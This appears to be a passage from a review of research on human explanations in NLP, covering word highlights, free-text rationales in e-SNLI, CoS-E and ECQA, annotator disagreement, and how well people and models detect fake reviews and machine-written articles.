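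The highlights improved each model's average score on between six and eight of the 14 tasks, but most of these gains were unreliable. The researchers calculated that only about 10 of the 56 model-task combinations improved consistently across the three runs, and half of those were for BERT. With so few runs, even this count is uncertain.

BERT did improve substantially in one difficult case, recognising arguments on topics that were missing from its training data. Its score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. A model trained on debates about the minimum wage may learn to rely on words about pay instead of signs that someone is arguing. Highlights can reduce its reliance on topic words, which don't help when the topic changes. The other three models did not reliably improve on this task.

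Sufficiency did not predict which highlights would help. In several tests, the models were even more likely to be right about texts whose highlights had looked insufficient. This is partly because of how Kamp and colleagues calculated sufficiency. They took the probability of the correct label given the full text and subtracted its probability given the marked words alone. The difference can be large only if the first probability is high, so a bad score for a highlight may just mean that the model could already classify the full text correctly.

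They also compared two ways of combining several people's highlights of the same hateful post. Keeping every word that anyone marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words everyone marked. This fits the earlier finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones, and is a reason not to discard a word just because labellers disagree about it.

### Highlights or more labels

People who are marking words could be labelling more texts instead. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a large scale in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* They used pathology reports from three American cancer registries, which need to record where in the body each cancer began. Specialists had chosen from 69 possible sites and marked 99,125 passages that supported their choices.

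The researchers trained two versions of a medical language model on 87,252 reports. They then added either 96,679 of the highlights, each as a short document with its own label, or the same number of new labelled reports. They tested every model on 22,012 other reports:

| Training material | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, extended model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Original reports and highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
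| Original reports and more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

More reports helped more than highlights in both cases. The gap was smaller for the extended model on a measure that gives rare and common cancers equal weight, where highlights raised the score from 0.597 to 0.617 and more reports raised it to 0.625. Keeping only the highlights with high sufficiency gave inconsistent results, as one would expect from the later study.

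Metzner and colleagues concluded that anyone who mainly wants accuracy should pay for more labelled reports. Their comparison supports this if new reports are available, but it used equal numbers of reports and highlights, which took different amounts of work. Reports averaged nearly 600 words and highlights about 14. The highlights came from reports the model already had, so they added no new patients. They also took less extra work than it might seem, because the specialists marked them while correcting labels, when they had to look for the evidence anyway. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting the label and the highlight together gives the most benefit for the effort.

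Software suggested a site for each report, and specialists highlighted a passage only when they disagreed with its first choice, so unusual or confusing reports may be overrepresented among those with highlights. The way the researchers used the highlights may also have affected the results, though their early attempts to guide the model word by word did worse.

These results do not contradict the film-review experiment, which used at most 1,600 training texts and a model with no prior language training. Metzner and colleagues tested small numbers of highlights, between 100 and 1,000 for each of ten common cancers, and found that overall performance usually fell. But they added these highlights to the full set of 87,252 reports, so their experiment doesn't show how much highlights would help someone who has only a few hundred labelled texts.

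They also trained the models on reports with the marked passages deleted. The basic model's accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.1%, and the extended model stayed at 90.0%. Models trained on the marked passages alone reached 80.1% and 78.0%. The specialists had presumably marked good evidence, but the models could learn nearly everything they needed from the rest of the report. The models could therefore be using quite different evidence from the specialists to choose a site.

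### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

Researchers also use human highlights to judge models' explanations. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets, including Zaidan's film reviews, so that developers could compare their models' highlights with human ones. One of its measures divides the number of words that two highlights share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. "Magnificent" and "Ruiz is magnificent" share one word out of three, so they would not match, even though both came from careful people.

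People who follow the same instructions agree much more than this. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The average for each dataset they checked was between 0.62 and 0.85, with film reviews at 0.71. A model's overlap with human highlights is therefore a fairly stable measure of whether it marks what people would mark.

But this overlap measures plausibility. Suppose a model was trained on many enthusiastic reviews of musicals, and classifies the invented review as positive because it contains the word "songs". An explanation that marks "songs" would be correct but have no overlap with either labeller. One that marks "magnificent", "sharp", "lovely" and "perfect" would overlap completely with the second labeller, so a developer who chose by overlap would pick it, even though those words had no effect on the prediction.

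DeYoung and colleagues were aware of this danger, and added deletion tests to check whether the words in a model's explanation had affected its prediction. They compared three ways of finding those words. One uses the model's attention. Another, the gradient, measures how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation. The last, LIME, makes many altered copies of the text and sees how the prediction changes. In each task all three explained the same trained model, so any differences came from the explanations. Higher is better throughout:

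| Method | Overlap, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Overlap, common-sense questions | Comprehensiveness, common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Random words | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

In both tasks, the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. On the common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random choices did, but removing the words it chose affected the model most. LIME has some advantage in a deletion test because it also works by altering the text. The measures do not always conflict, since LIME came first on both in fact-checking and the sentence pairs.

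Overlap with human highlights also depends on how researchers count it. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects some words from a film review and then predicts the label from those words alone. They trained one version on human highlights as well as labels, and the other on labels only. The two versions labelled reviews about equally well, with scores of 0.914 and 0.920. The version trained on highlights had more overlap when the researchers counted matching passages (0.124 against 0.012), but slightly less when they counted individual words (0.285 against 0.322).

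There is still a good case for measuring overlap. Someone checking a pathology report that software has coded as breast cancer wants to see the passage that supports the code. Highlighting the hospital's name doesn't help her, even if the name drove the prediction. Where human judgement sets the correct label, low overlap is also a useful warning that a model may be relying on a short cut, such as the word "songs". DeYoung and colleagues did not treat overlap as the main measure, and they called their table of scores a "results board" rather than a leaderboard.

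The order of the tests matters because a developer needs to know that an explanation is faithful before using overlap to find out whether people would accept the model's real reasons. If the explanation is not faithful, high overlap may only make it more convincing. For Wikipedia comments that contain no attack, overlap is no use even if the explanation is faithful, because the labellers marked nothing and any word in the explanation would count as a mistake.

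## Explaining in a sentence why one statement follows from another

When someone marks only "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences conflict, the reader has to infer that nobody can sit and lie down at once. A free-text explanation, written in the person's own words, can state that link and its direction. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a model highlights "woman" and "person", nobody can tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman.

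The e-SNLI dataset covers natural language inference, in which a labeller reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one pair, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The label is entailment even though someone could lean over a truck without touching it, so the labels reflect what people would ordinarily conclude rather than strict logic.

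The pairs came from SNLI, an older dataset of about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and online workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. Camburu and colleagues asked 6,325 other workers to explain the labels. As Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) note in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, these were therefore written after the labels, by people who had not chosen them. The explanations can justify a label, but they are not a record of how anyone chose it.

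### Rules for writing the sentence

Camburu and colleagues wanted to know why each pair had its label, but like the researchers who collected highlights, they gave workers narrower instructions instead of asking that open question. A worker first marked the words she considered essential, then wrote an explanation that repeated at least half of them with the same spelling. Requiring all of them might have forced her to write ungrammatically. She also had to use some words she had not marked, since an explanation has to connect the marked words. The web page rejected anything shorter than three words and any copy of the premise or hypothesis.

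The marking rules depended on the label. For entailment, the worker had to mark at least one word in the premise. For contradiction, she had to mark at least one word in each sentence, because the conflict is between the two. For neutral pairs, she could mark words only in the hypothesis, because it contains the unsupported detail. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The explanation reads: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

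That worker did more than she had to. Camburu and colleagues accepted a single reason for a neutral or contradiction label, because one unsupported detail leaves a hypothesis undetermined and one conflict with the premise contradicts it. Entailment requires every part of the hypothesis to be true, so they asked for a justification of every part that was not already in the premise.

Some workers used sentences that would pass the checks for any pair. For example, "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" fits every neutral pair without explaining why the pair is neutral. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched the whole dataset for close matches, and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched.

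### Why obvious conclusions are hard to explain

The researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that mentioned only some of the required reasons. The error rate was 7.3% for neutral pairs, 9.4% for contradictions and 19.6% for entailments. Some of this difference comes from the stricter standard for entailment. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave one reason where the pair needed several. Another problem was that in many entailment pairs, the hypothesis hardly differed from part of the premise.

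In an example from Tan, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The worker's explanation, "The men are attending the festival," repeats the hypothesis with two small words changed, which was enough to get past the check for copies.

It is hard to say what she should have written. She could have said that men in green hats are men and that a gay pride festival is a festival, but few people would find either informative. Both rely on the general rule that a description usually stays true when some of its detail is removed. A worker explaining a neutral pair only has to name something missing from the premise, but in an obvious entailment nothing is missing, so she can only explain a step that everyone takes for granted. The one debatable step in this pair is from "appear to be attending" to "are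 attending", and she didn't explain it.

A worker who avoids repetition may invent a link instead. In Tan's other example, the premise is that several bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker wrote that the presence of spectators implies a bike competition. This would weakly support a hypothesis about a race, but it has nothing to do with the road.

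Later users of the dataset removed some of the repetition. For *NILE* (2020), a system that generates explanations for each possible label, Kumar and Talukdar dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000 of some 549,000 examples. The festival explanation would have passed this filter too, because of the two changed words.

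### Commonsense questions

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) used looser rules to collect explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They asked workers why the given answer was the most appropriate one. Workers marked relevant words in the question and then wrote a short explanation, which had to be at least four words long and could not simply be a piece of the question or of an answer choice. The researchers replaced explanations that followed a template, such as that the answer was the only correct option. The resulting dataset is called CoS-E.

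One question in the CoS-E dataset asks what results from applying for a job, and the right answer is "being employed". *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) quotes the dataset's explanation, "being employed applying for job". It has five words and joins the answer to part of the question, so it satisfies the dataset's rules without explaining anything. The misspelt phrase "rivers flow trough valleys" also recurs in the dataset, which suggests that somebody pasted it repeatedly.

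A later dataset, ECQA, covers the same questions and was meant to fix these problems. Its workers had to explain why the right answer was right and why each of the others was wrong. For the job question, ECQA's explanation is that an application leads to an interview, which results in being employed, and that applying may not lead to the other options. The first half supplies a missing step, but the second only asserts that the other answers are wrong, although anxiety, one of the options, is a common result of applying for a job.

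*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports that ECQA explanations average 64 words or word fragments, compared with 9 for CoS-E explanations of the same version of the questions. Asking about every option evidently makes people write more. It also lets them compare options, and saying why one option beats another is often easier than saying why it is correct. But neither set of rules can ensure that a sentence contains a reason.

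### Early attempts to train on explanations

Camburu and colleagues trained a model to label pairs of statements and explain its labels. The model was right about 84% of the time whether or not it had learned to explain. When they read its explanations for correctly labelled pairs, they found only 35% correct. Another version wrote the explanation first and then chose a label from the explanation alone. Its explanations were correct 64% of the time, but its labels only 82%.

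BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, did not show how bad the first model's explanations were. The model's explanations scored 22.4 and a third person's scored 22.5 when each was compared with two human explanations of the same pair. People explain the same label in such different words that overlap with a human explanation is only weak evidence that an explanation is right.

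The explanations were more useful for exposing a shortcut. The workers who wrote the SNLI hypotheses had habits, such as using "sleeping" in contradictions, so a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Given only the hypotheses, one model labeled 66 of 100 test pairs correctly, while another wrote correct explanations for only about 7. A developer who asked for explanations as well as labels would have noticed that something was wrong.

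Rajani and colleagues reported better results when they used CoS-E to train a language model to write explanations, then gave those explanations to a second model as extra input. This improved on the best previous score on CommonsenseQA by 10%. But Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed this and similar work in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* and concluded that generating explanations had not led to sustained gains in accuracy.

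Hase and Bansal tried another method, in which a system searched the training data for explanations of examples similar to each new one and gave them to the model along with it. The system never used an explanation of the new example itself, since nobody would have written one. They first tested this on an artificial task where each input was a string of numbers. The label depended on which of two particular numbers occurred more often, and the explanation listed the numbers that might need counting. The model was right more than 98% of the time with 5,000 explained examples, compared with 87% with 50,000 unexplained ones.

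On e-SNLI, the method barely changed accuracy. With 5,000 training examples, accuracy was 84.8% without explanations and 85.0% with them. With the full training set, the figures were 91.1% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the result was the same on two other datasets.

The artificial task suggests some reasons. An explanation has to add information that the model could not easily infer from the example, and it has to be relevant to other examples that the model can match it with. One e-SNLI explanation says that not all babies are blonde. The model could probably infer this already, and it doesn't help with a sentence about firefighters. The model also has to be able to interpret the explanation. When Hase and Bansal listed only the two numbers that mattered, the model did much worse than when they listed all the candidates. It treated the two numbers as more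 numbers at the end of the string, whereas a person would have taken them as an instruction to count those numbers.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

Yao and colleagues did give the model the explanation that a person had written for the very example it had to answer. They tested a model called T5 in three ways. It had explanations neither in training nor in the test, or only in the test, or in both:

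| Dataset | No explanations | Only in the test | In training and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E, newer version | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |

They combined the results into a score for how helpful a dataset's explanations are:

Score = (accuracy with explanations in both − accuracy with none) + (accuracy with explanations only in the test − accuracy with none)

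This is 0.417 + 0.174 = 0.591 for ECQA and 0.074 − 0.231 = −0.157 for e-SNLI. Yao and colleagues concluded that even CoS-E explanations, which earlier researchers had called noisy, can help a model.

The scores in the last column are high mostly because the explanations reveal so much. An ECQA explanation identifies the right option and rejects the rest, so a model that has learned to read it hardly needs the question. Camburu and colleagues had already found that a model could name the right e-SNLI label 96.8% of the time from the explanation alone. Hase and Bansal warned that researchers could mistake the benefit of such human labelling for an improvement in the model. Getting 98.9% on new questions would require someone who already knew the answers to write an explanation for each one.

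When Yao and colleagues trained T5 to produce explanations instead of reading them, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA and from 69.5% to 64.6% on the older version of CoS-E.

The e-SNLI scores also differed by label. For T5, they were 0.13 for entailment, 0.09 for contradiction and −0.48 for neutral pairs. Yao and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble with negation, since people explain neutral pairs by saying what the premise does not imply. People's explanations helped T5 most on entailment, the label for which those explanations were worst. One possible reason is that an explanation that merely repeats the hypothesis seems to confirm it, which is a good hint that the answer is "entailment". If so, an explanation can help a model choose the right label without giving any reason for it.

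### Readers compare human and model explanations

By 2021, language models could write explanations after seeing only a few examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released the year before, between 8 and 24 explained examples and then a new one with its correct label. For 250 items from each dataset, three people compared GPT-3's explanation with the one from the dataset. GPT-3 saw examples from the dataset in one round, and examples that the researchers had written carefully themselves in another:

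| Dataset | Examples shown to GPT-3 | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | From the dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | From the dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | By the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | From the dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | By the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

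The careful examples made a large difference, although there were only 115 of them. Someone who wants explanations in a particular style may therefore do better to write a hundred good ones than to buy thousands of hasty ones. The comparison also partly reflects the rules for collecting human explanations, since GPT-3 did best against the dataset with the least informative ones.

These preferences measure plausibility, and the readers often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect. When readers rated explanations one at a time, their overall judgment was most closely related to grammar and hardly related to whether the explanation contained anything new. GPT-3's sentences were more grammatical than the human ones, but the human sentences from ECQA and e-SNLI gave more new information and supported the label better.

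Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed that people judge explanations instead of writing them. All three readers accepted GPT-3's first explanation for 46% of the commonsense questions and 32% of the inference pairs. When GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item, all three readers accepted at least one of them for 80% of the questions and 51% of the pairs. Recognising a good reason is easier than composing one. The chick sexer Carlson, for example, had never drawn his rule but approved a sketch of it. But if readers approve explanations because they read well, any model trained on their choices will learn the same preference.

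### Explanations in prompts

Developers now often put explained examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared three sources of explanations for this purpose. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had previously got wrong, along with their correct answers. The explanations came from the dataset, from the model itself or from an outside model, either GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. Every explainer knew the correct answer. These are the average accuracies of the four models:

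| Prompt | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| Examples without explanations | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Examples with human explanations | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| Examples with the model's own explanations | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| Examples with GPT-4o-mini's explanations | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Examples with o3-mini's explanations | 78.0% | 60.8% |

Examples helped on both tasks, but adding human explanations to them did not. The differences of −1.8 and +0.2 points are smaller than the usual 3 to 4 point variation between runs with human explanations. Explanations from other sources did not clearly improve on plain examples either, and those from o3-mini cancelled nearly all the benefit of the examples on e-SNLI.

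Dhaini and colleagues concluded that explanations often improve accuracy, but their evidence comes mainly from other tasks. With o3-mini's explanations, accuracy rose from 59% to 81% at spotting sarcasm and from 67% to 92% at evaluating logical expressions. They had no human explanations for these tasks, so they could not test whether people's would have worked as well.

They also shuffled the explanations, pairing each example with one written for a different example from the same dataset. If the models were using the content of the explanations, this should have lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by 10.6 points with human explanations and by 16.2 points with GPT-4o-mini's. On ECQA, it fell by 12.4 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations but barely changed with human ones, rising by 0.2 points.

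The ECQA result suggests that the models made little use of the human explanations for each question. On e-SNLI, the explanations evidently did affect the models' answers, since wrong ones misled them, but the right ones added little to the examples. The sizes of these effects are rough because Dhaini and colleagues compared the shuffled prompts with prompts whose examples they had selected for the faithfulness of the model's own explanations. The choice of examples may therefore account for part of each difference.

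### The same label for different reasons

All these tests assume the label is settled and measure whether the explanation helps a model reach it. But people often choose different labels in natural language inference, and their explanations can show what they disagree about. This works best when each person explains their own label, as annotators did in two smaller datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a trained annotator sort more than 3,300 explanations from these datasets into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on the meaning of a word, background knowledge or the fact that the premise doesn't mention something.

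They then compared four people's answers to the same items. Even when all four chose the same label, any two gave the same kind of reason only 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Pairs who gave the same kind of reason agreed on the label more often than pairs who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. This is partly due to how the categories are defined, because someone who says that the premise doesn't mention a detail will nearly always choose "neutral". The categories are also broad, so two people who both rely on background knowledge can have different facts in mind.

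Annotators differed in how they explained their labels. One LiveNLI annotator used background knowledge to make an inference in 54% of her explanations, and another did so in 16%. If a dataset keeps only one explanation for each label, what a model learns about good reasons may depend on who wrote the explanations.

Riedler and colleagues tested whether people keep their reasons when the evidence changes. They took 225 pairs labelled neutral in SNLI and had five people judge each one, first with the caption as the premise and later with the photograph it described. Each person gave a label, an explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 6. On average, people did not agree more when they saw the photograph, even though it shows much that a caption omits. Agreement rose for 63 pairs and fell for 85.

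For the 170 pairs on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, the researchers compared each person's two explanations, 850 comparisons in all. Both the label and the reason had changed in 414 cases, both had stayed the same in 234, and only the reason had changed in 157. When people kept their label and their reasons were clear enough to compare, the reason had changed about 40% of the time. They had new evidence to cite, so this doesn't mean they were inconsistent. But a researcher who looked only at the labels would have concluded that the photograph had made no difference in the 157 cases. The 40% share may be unusually high, because Riedler and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs whose label was likely to change with the photograph.

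Many of the disagreements were between people who were fairly confident in different readings. With captions, average confidence was 5.4 when all five people agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. With photographs, the figures were 5.4 and 4.8.

### Telling a mistake from another reading

Hong and colleagues give an example in which the explanations are more informative than the labels. In the premise, an author begins with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose "contradiction" and one chose "neutral", so a majority vote would settle on "contradiction".

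The annotator who chose "neutral" wrote that the premise gives no information about whether the hunches were plausible. One who chose "contradiction" reasoned that someone planning to write about a topic probably knows enough to form sensible opinions about it. This is debatable, but it is a real argument from background knowledge. Another who chose "contradiction" wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." This is the same reason the first annotator gave for "neutral". Under the task's definitions, a claim that the premise doesn't mention is neutral, so this annotator had probably treated "not supported" as "false".

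The three votes for "contradiction" should therefore be treated differently. The argument about what authors usually know is a reason to keep both labels, because people who understand the task can read the pair either way. The remark about what was not stated is a reason to correct a label or explain the instructions again. Training a model on that remark would be harmful, because it would teach the model that anything unmentioned is untrue. But the remark is more useful than a polished sentence to the person who maintains the dataset, because it shows exactly where the labeller went wrong.

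An explanation doesn't have to be faithful for this to work, because a reviewer only has to check whether the stated reason supports the label. As the festival example shows, a bad reason doesn't prove the label is wrong, but a reviewer who finds one knows where to look.

Checking these explanations takes work. VariErr, a dataset for separating errors from real differences of interpretation, has 1,933 explanations for 500 items, and people made 7,732 judgements about whether the explanations were valid, four for each one. A reviewer could save time by reading only the explanations for items with conflicting labels, but would miss any mistake that all the labellers made.

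## Spotting fake reviews and machine-written articles

Whether a hotel reviewer really stayed at the hotel doesn't depend on what readers agree on, unlike the label of a sentence pair. Spotting fake reviews is therefore a discovery task, and readers may be unable to do it. They will still explain their verdicts if asked, and researchers who know the facts can check both the verdicts and the reasons.

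### Fake hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, made sure they knew which reviews were fake by commissioning them. They paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review that sounded like a customer's. For comparison, they took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of similar length, covering the same 20 Chicago hotels. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which are more likely to be fake, but a few of the remaining TripAdvisor reviews may still have been fake.

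Three students each judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They got 99, 91 and 85 right, where guessing would get about 80, and only the first student did reliably better than guessing. They were too trusting, and caught only 29, 15 and 29 of the 80 fakes. Their agreement with one another was barely above chance, with a score of 0.11.

A simple classifier based on words, word pairs and categories of words was right 89.8% of the time, even though its training data included no reviews of the hotels it was tested on. "Chicago", "my husband", "luxury" and "vacation" counted towards a fake, while "bathroom", "floor", "location" and "small" counted towards a genuine review. This fits other research suggesting that liars have trouble inventing spatial detail. "I" was also more common in fake reviews, although earlier studies had found that liars use it less. Ott and colleagues speculated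 that the workers were trying to sound as if they had stayed at the hotels.

### Reasons for a guess

Ott and colleagues did not report asking the students for reasons. If the third student had given a reason for each of her 160 verdicts, 75 of those reasons would have supported a false label. Discarding them would not make the other 85 trustworthy, because someone guessing would also have been right about 80 times. For example, distrusting short reviews would have been a useless reason, since the researchers had matched the lengths of the real and fake reviews, but about half of the verdicts she based on it would still have been correct.

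According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people may be poor at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few good cues to find. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) examined both possibilities for machine-written text in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a language model had written online profiles, such as those of job-seekers and daters. In the three main experiments, people were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or telling them after each answer whether they were right made little difference.

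However, people agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, which suggests that they shared some mistaken beliefs. When participants explained one of their verdicts, 40% mentioned the content, such as family life, and 28% mentioned grammar. Jakesch and colleagues used these explanations only as a source of features to test. They calculated which features went with people's verdicts and which went with the true source:

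| Feature of the profile | People's verdicts | True source |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | More often "machine" | More often machine |
| Nonsensical | More often "machine" | More often machine |
| Grammatical problems | More often "machine" | More often human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More often "machine" | More often human |
| Family topics or first-person speech | More often "human" | No clear difference |

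People who do barely better than chance can therefore mention good cues in their reasons, but the bad cues cancel them out. Nobody could have told the good cues from the bad ones by reading the explanations.

Jakesch and colleagues asked another 1,300 people whether the profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. A rule that counted a profile as machine-written if at least one rater called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked directly whether a person or a machine had written it. Some of the gain may come from combining two or three people's answers. But people evidently noticed useful clues in the profiles that they failed to use when they judged who had written them.

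Language models can now write fake reviews too. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people correctly judged whether product reviews were real or machine-written fakes 50.8% of the time, and the language models tested did no better. Unlike Ott's students, people were too suspicious of positive reviews. They were also especially likely to believe fake negative ones.

### Borrowing a model's cues

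If a classifier has found cues that people miss, it might be able to pass them on. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with the hotel reviews and a classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each participant judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for correct answers. People without help were right 51.1% of the time. Highlighting the ten words that mattered most to the classifier, without revealing its verdict, helped only slightly. Showing the verdict helped much more:

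| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlights seem to have worked partly by making people trust the classifier. People followed its verdict 78.7% of the time when they saw the real highlights and 73.4% of the time when the highlighted words were random. Even with random highlights, they were significantly more likely to follow the verdict than when they saw it without any highlights.

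In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried teaching people the cues beforehand, with written guidelines, marked examples or both. People were then right about 60% of the time without further help, and about 70% of the time when words were highlighted in red as signs of a fake review or green as signs of a genuine one. The improvement is weak evidence that they understood the cues, because people can often work out the classifier's verdict by comparing the amounts of red and green. Also showing them the verdict did not significantly improve their accuracy.

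Lai and colleagues also interviewed 16 students who had tried the tutorials. All 12 who had seen marked examples were confused about why particular words pointed to a fake, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. The researchers' explanation for "Chicago" is that people who only imagine a stay name the city instead of specific places. This is plausible, but the classifier had learned only that the word was common in fakes. People can therefore invent an explanation for a good cue, and a cue that works for Chicago hotels may not help with reviews of hotels in Boston.

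### Readers who can tell

Some people are very good at spotting machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 articles from American publications and had language models write another 150 from the same headlines. Readers judged whether each article was machine-written, marked the clues they had used and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

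On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones. Five people who often used the models for writing or editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The two groups' average confidence was much closer, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The second group then judged the other 240 articles, some of which the researchers had disguised by paraphrasing them or telling the model to avoid known signs of machine writing. The group's majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

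Frequent use of language models was not enough to make someone an expert. Russell and colleagues recruited ten people with backgrounds similar to their best early reader's, and only four passed both screening tests. The second test was the first batch of 60 articles, so selection partly explains the experts' scores on that batch, and their results on the next 240 are better evidence.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar, originality and the sound of the quotations each in 22% to 25%. They knew particular words that models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the less experienced readers suspected any fancy word. Those readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the human authors made more grammatical errors.

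Even an expert's cues can stop working. One expert relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT and did worse on articles by Claude, another company's model. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This expert caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches. The next model, o1-Pro, was newer and wrote more informally, and the same expert caught only 5 of its 30 articles and none of its 30 disguised ones. The other experts noticed different things, so the majority verdict stayed accurate.

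Later studies also found large differences between groups. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news articles written by humans from those written by six language models. Knowing the subject may not help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. But in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them written by Claude, and was right about 108.

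Practice with feedback may account for some of the difference. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found that 254 Czech speakers began with wrong ideas about how rigid and readable machine writing would be. They improved when they learned immediately whether each answer was right. Feedback had not helped the people who judged online profiles, perhaps because short profiles contain fewer clues.

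### From explanations to instructions

Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then gave the guidebook to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it to judge the articles. Without the guidebook, GPT-4o had caught 107 of the 150 machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 10 of the 150 human ones. With it, GPT-4o caught 114 and wrongly flagged 13, a net gain of only four correct verdicts out of 300. The guidebook made another model, o1, more cautious. With it, o1 flagged no human articles, but it caught 9 of the 30 articles written by Claude, down from 20.

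The guidebook made a larger difference when GPT-4o had to describe an article's features before giving its verdict. When it had to do this, it caught 63 machine-written articles without the guidebook and 117 with it. Asking for reasons had made the model much worse at catching them, and telling it what to look for made up for that loss. It was still far behind the experts.

The results on the disguised articles suggest that the guidebook did not capture everything the experts could do. The model that wrote these articles had used the guidebook to avoid the listed clues, yet the experts' majority verdict was right about all 30, while GPT-4o caught one. The experts may have noticed clues the guidebook didn't list, such as how often the articles gave people titles like "Dr.", or they may have been better than GPT-4o at spotting listed clues that remained.

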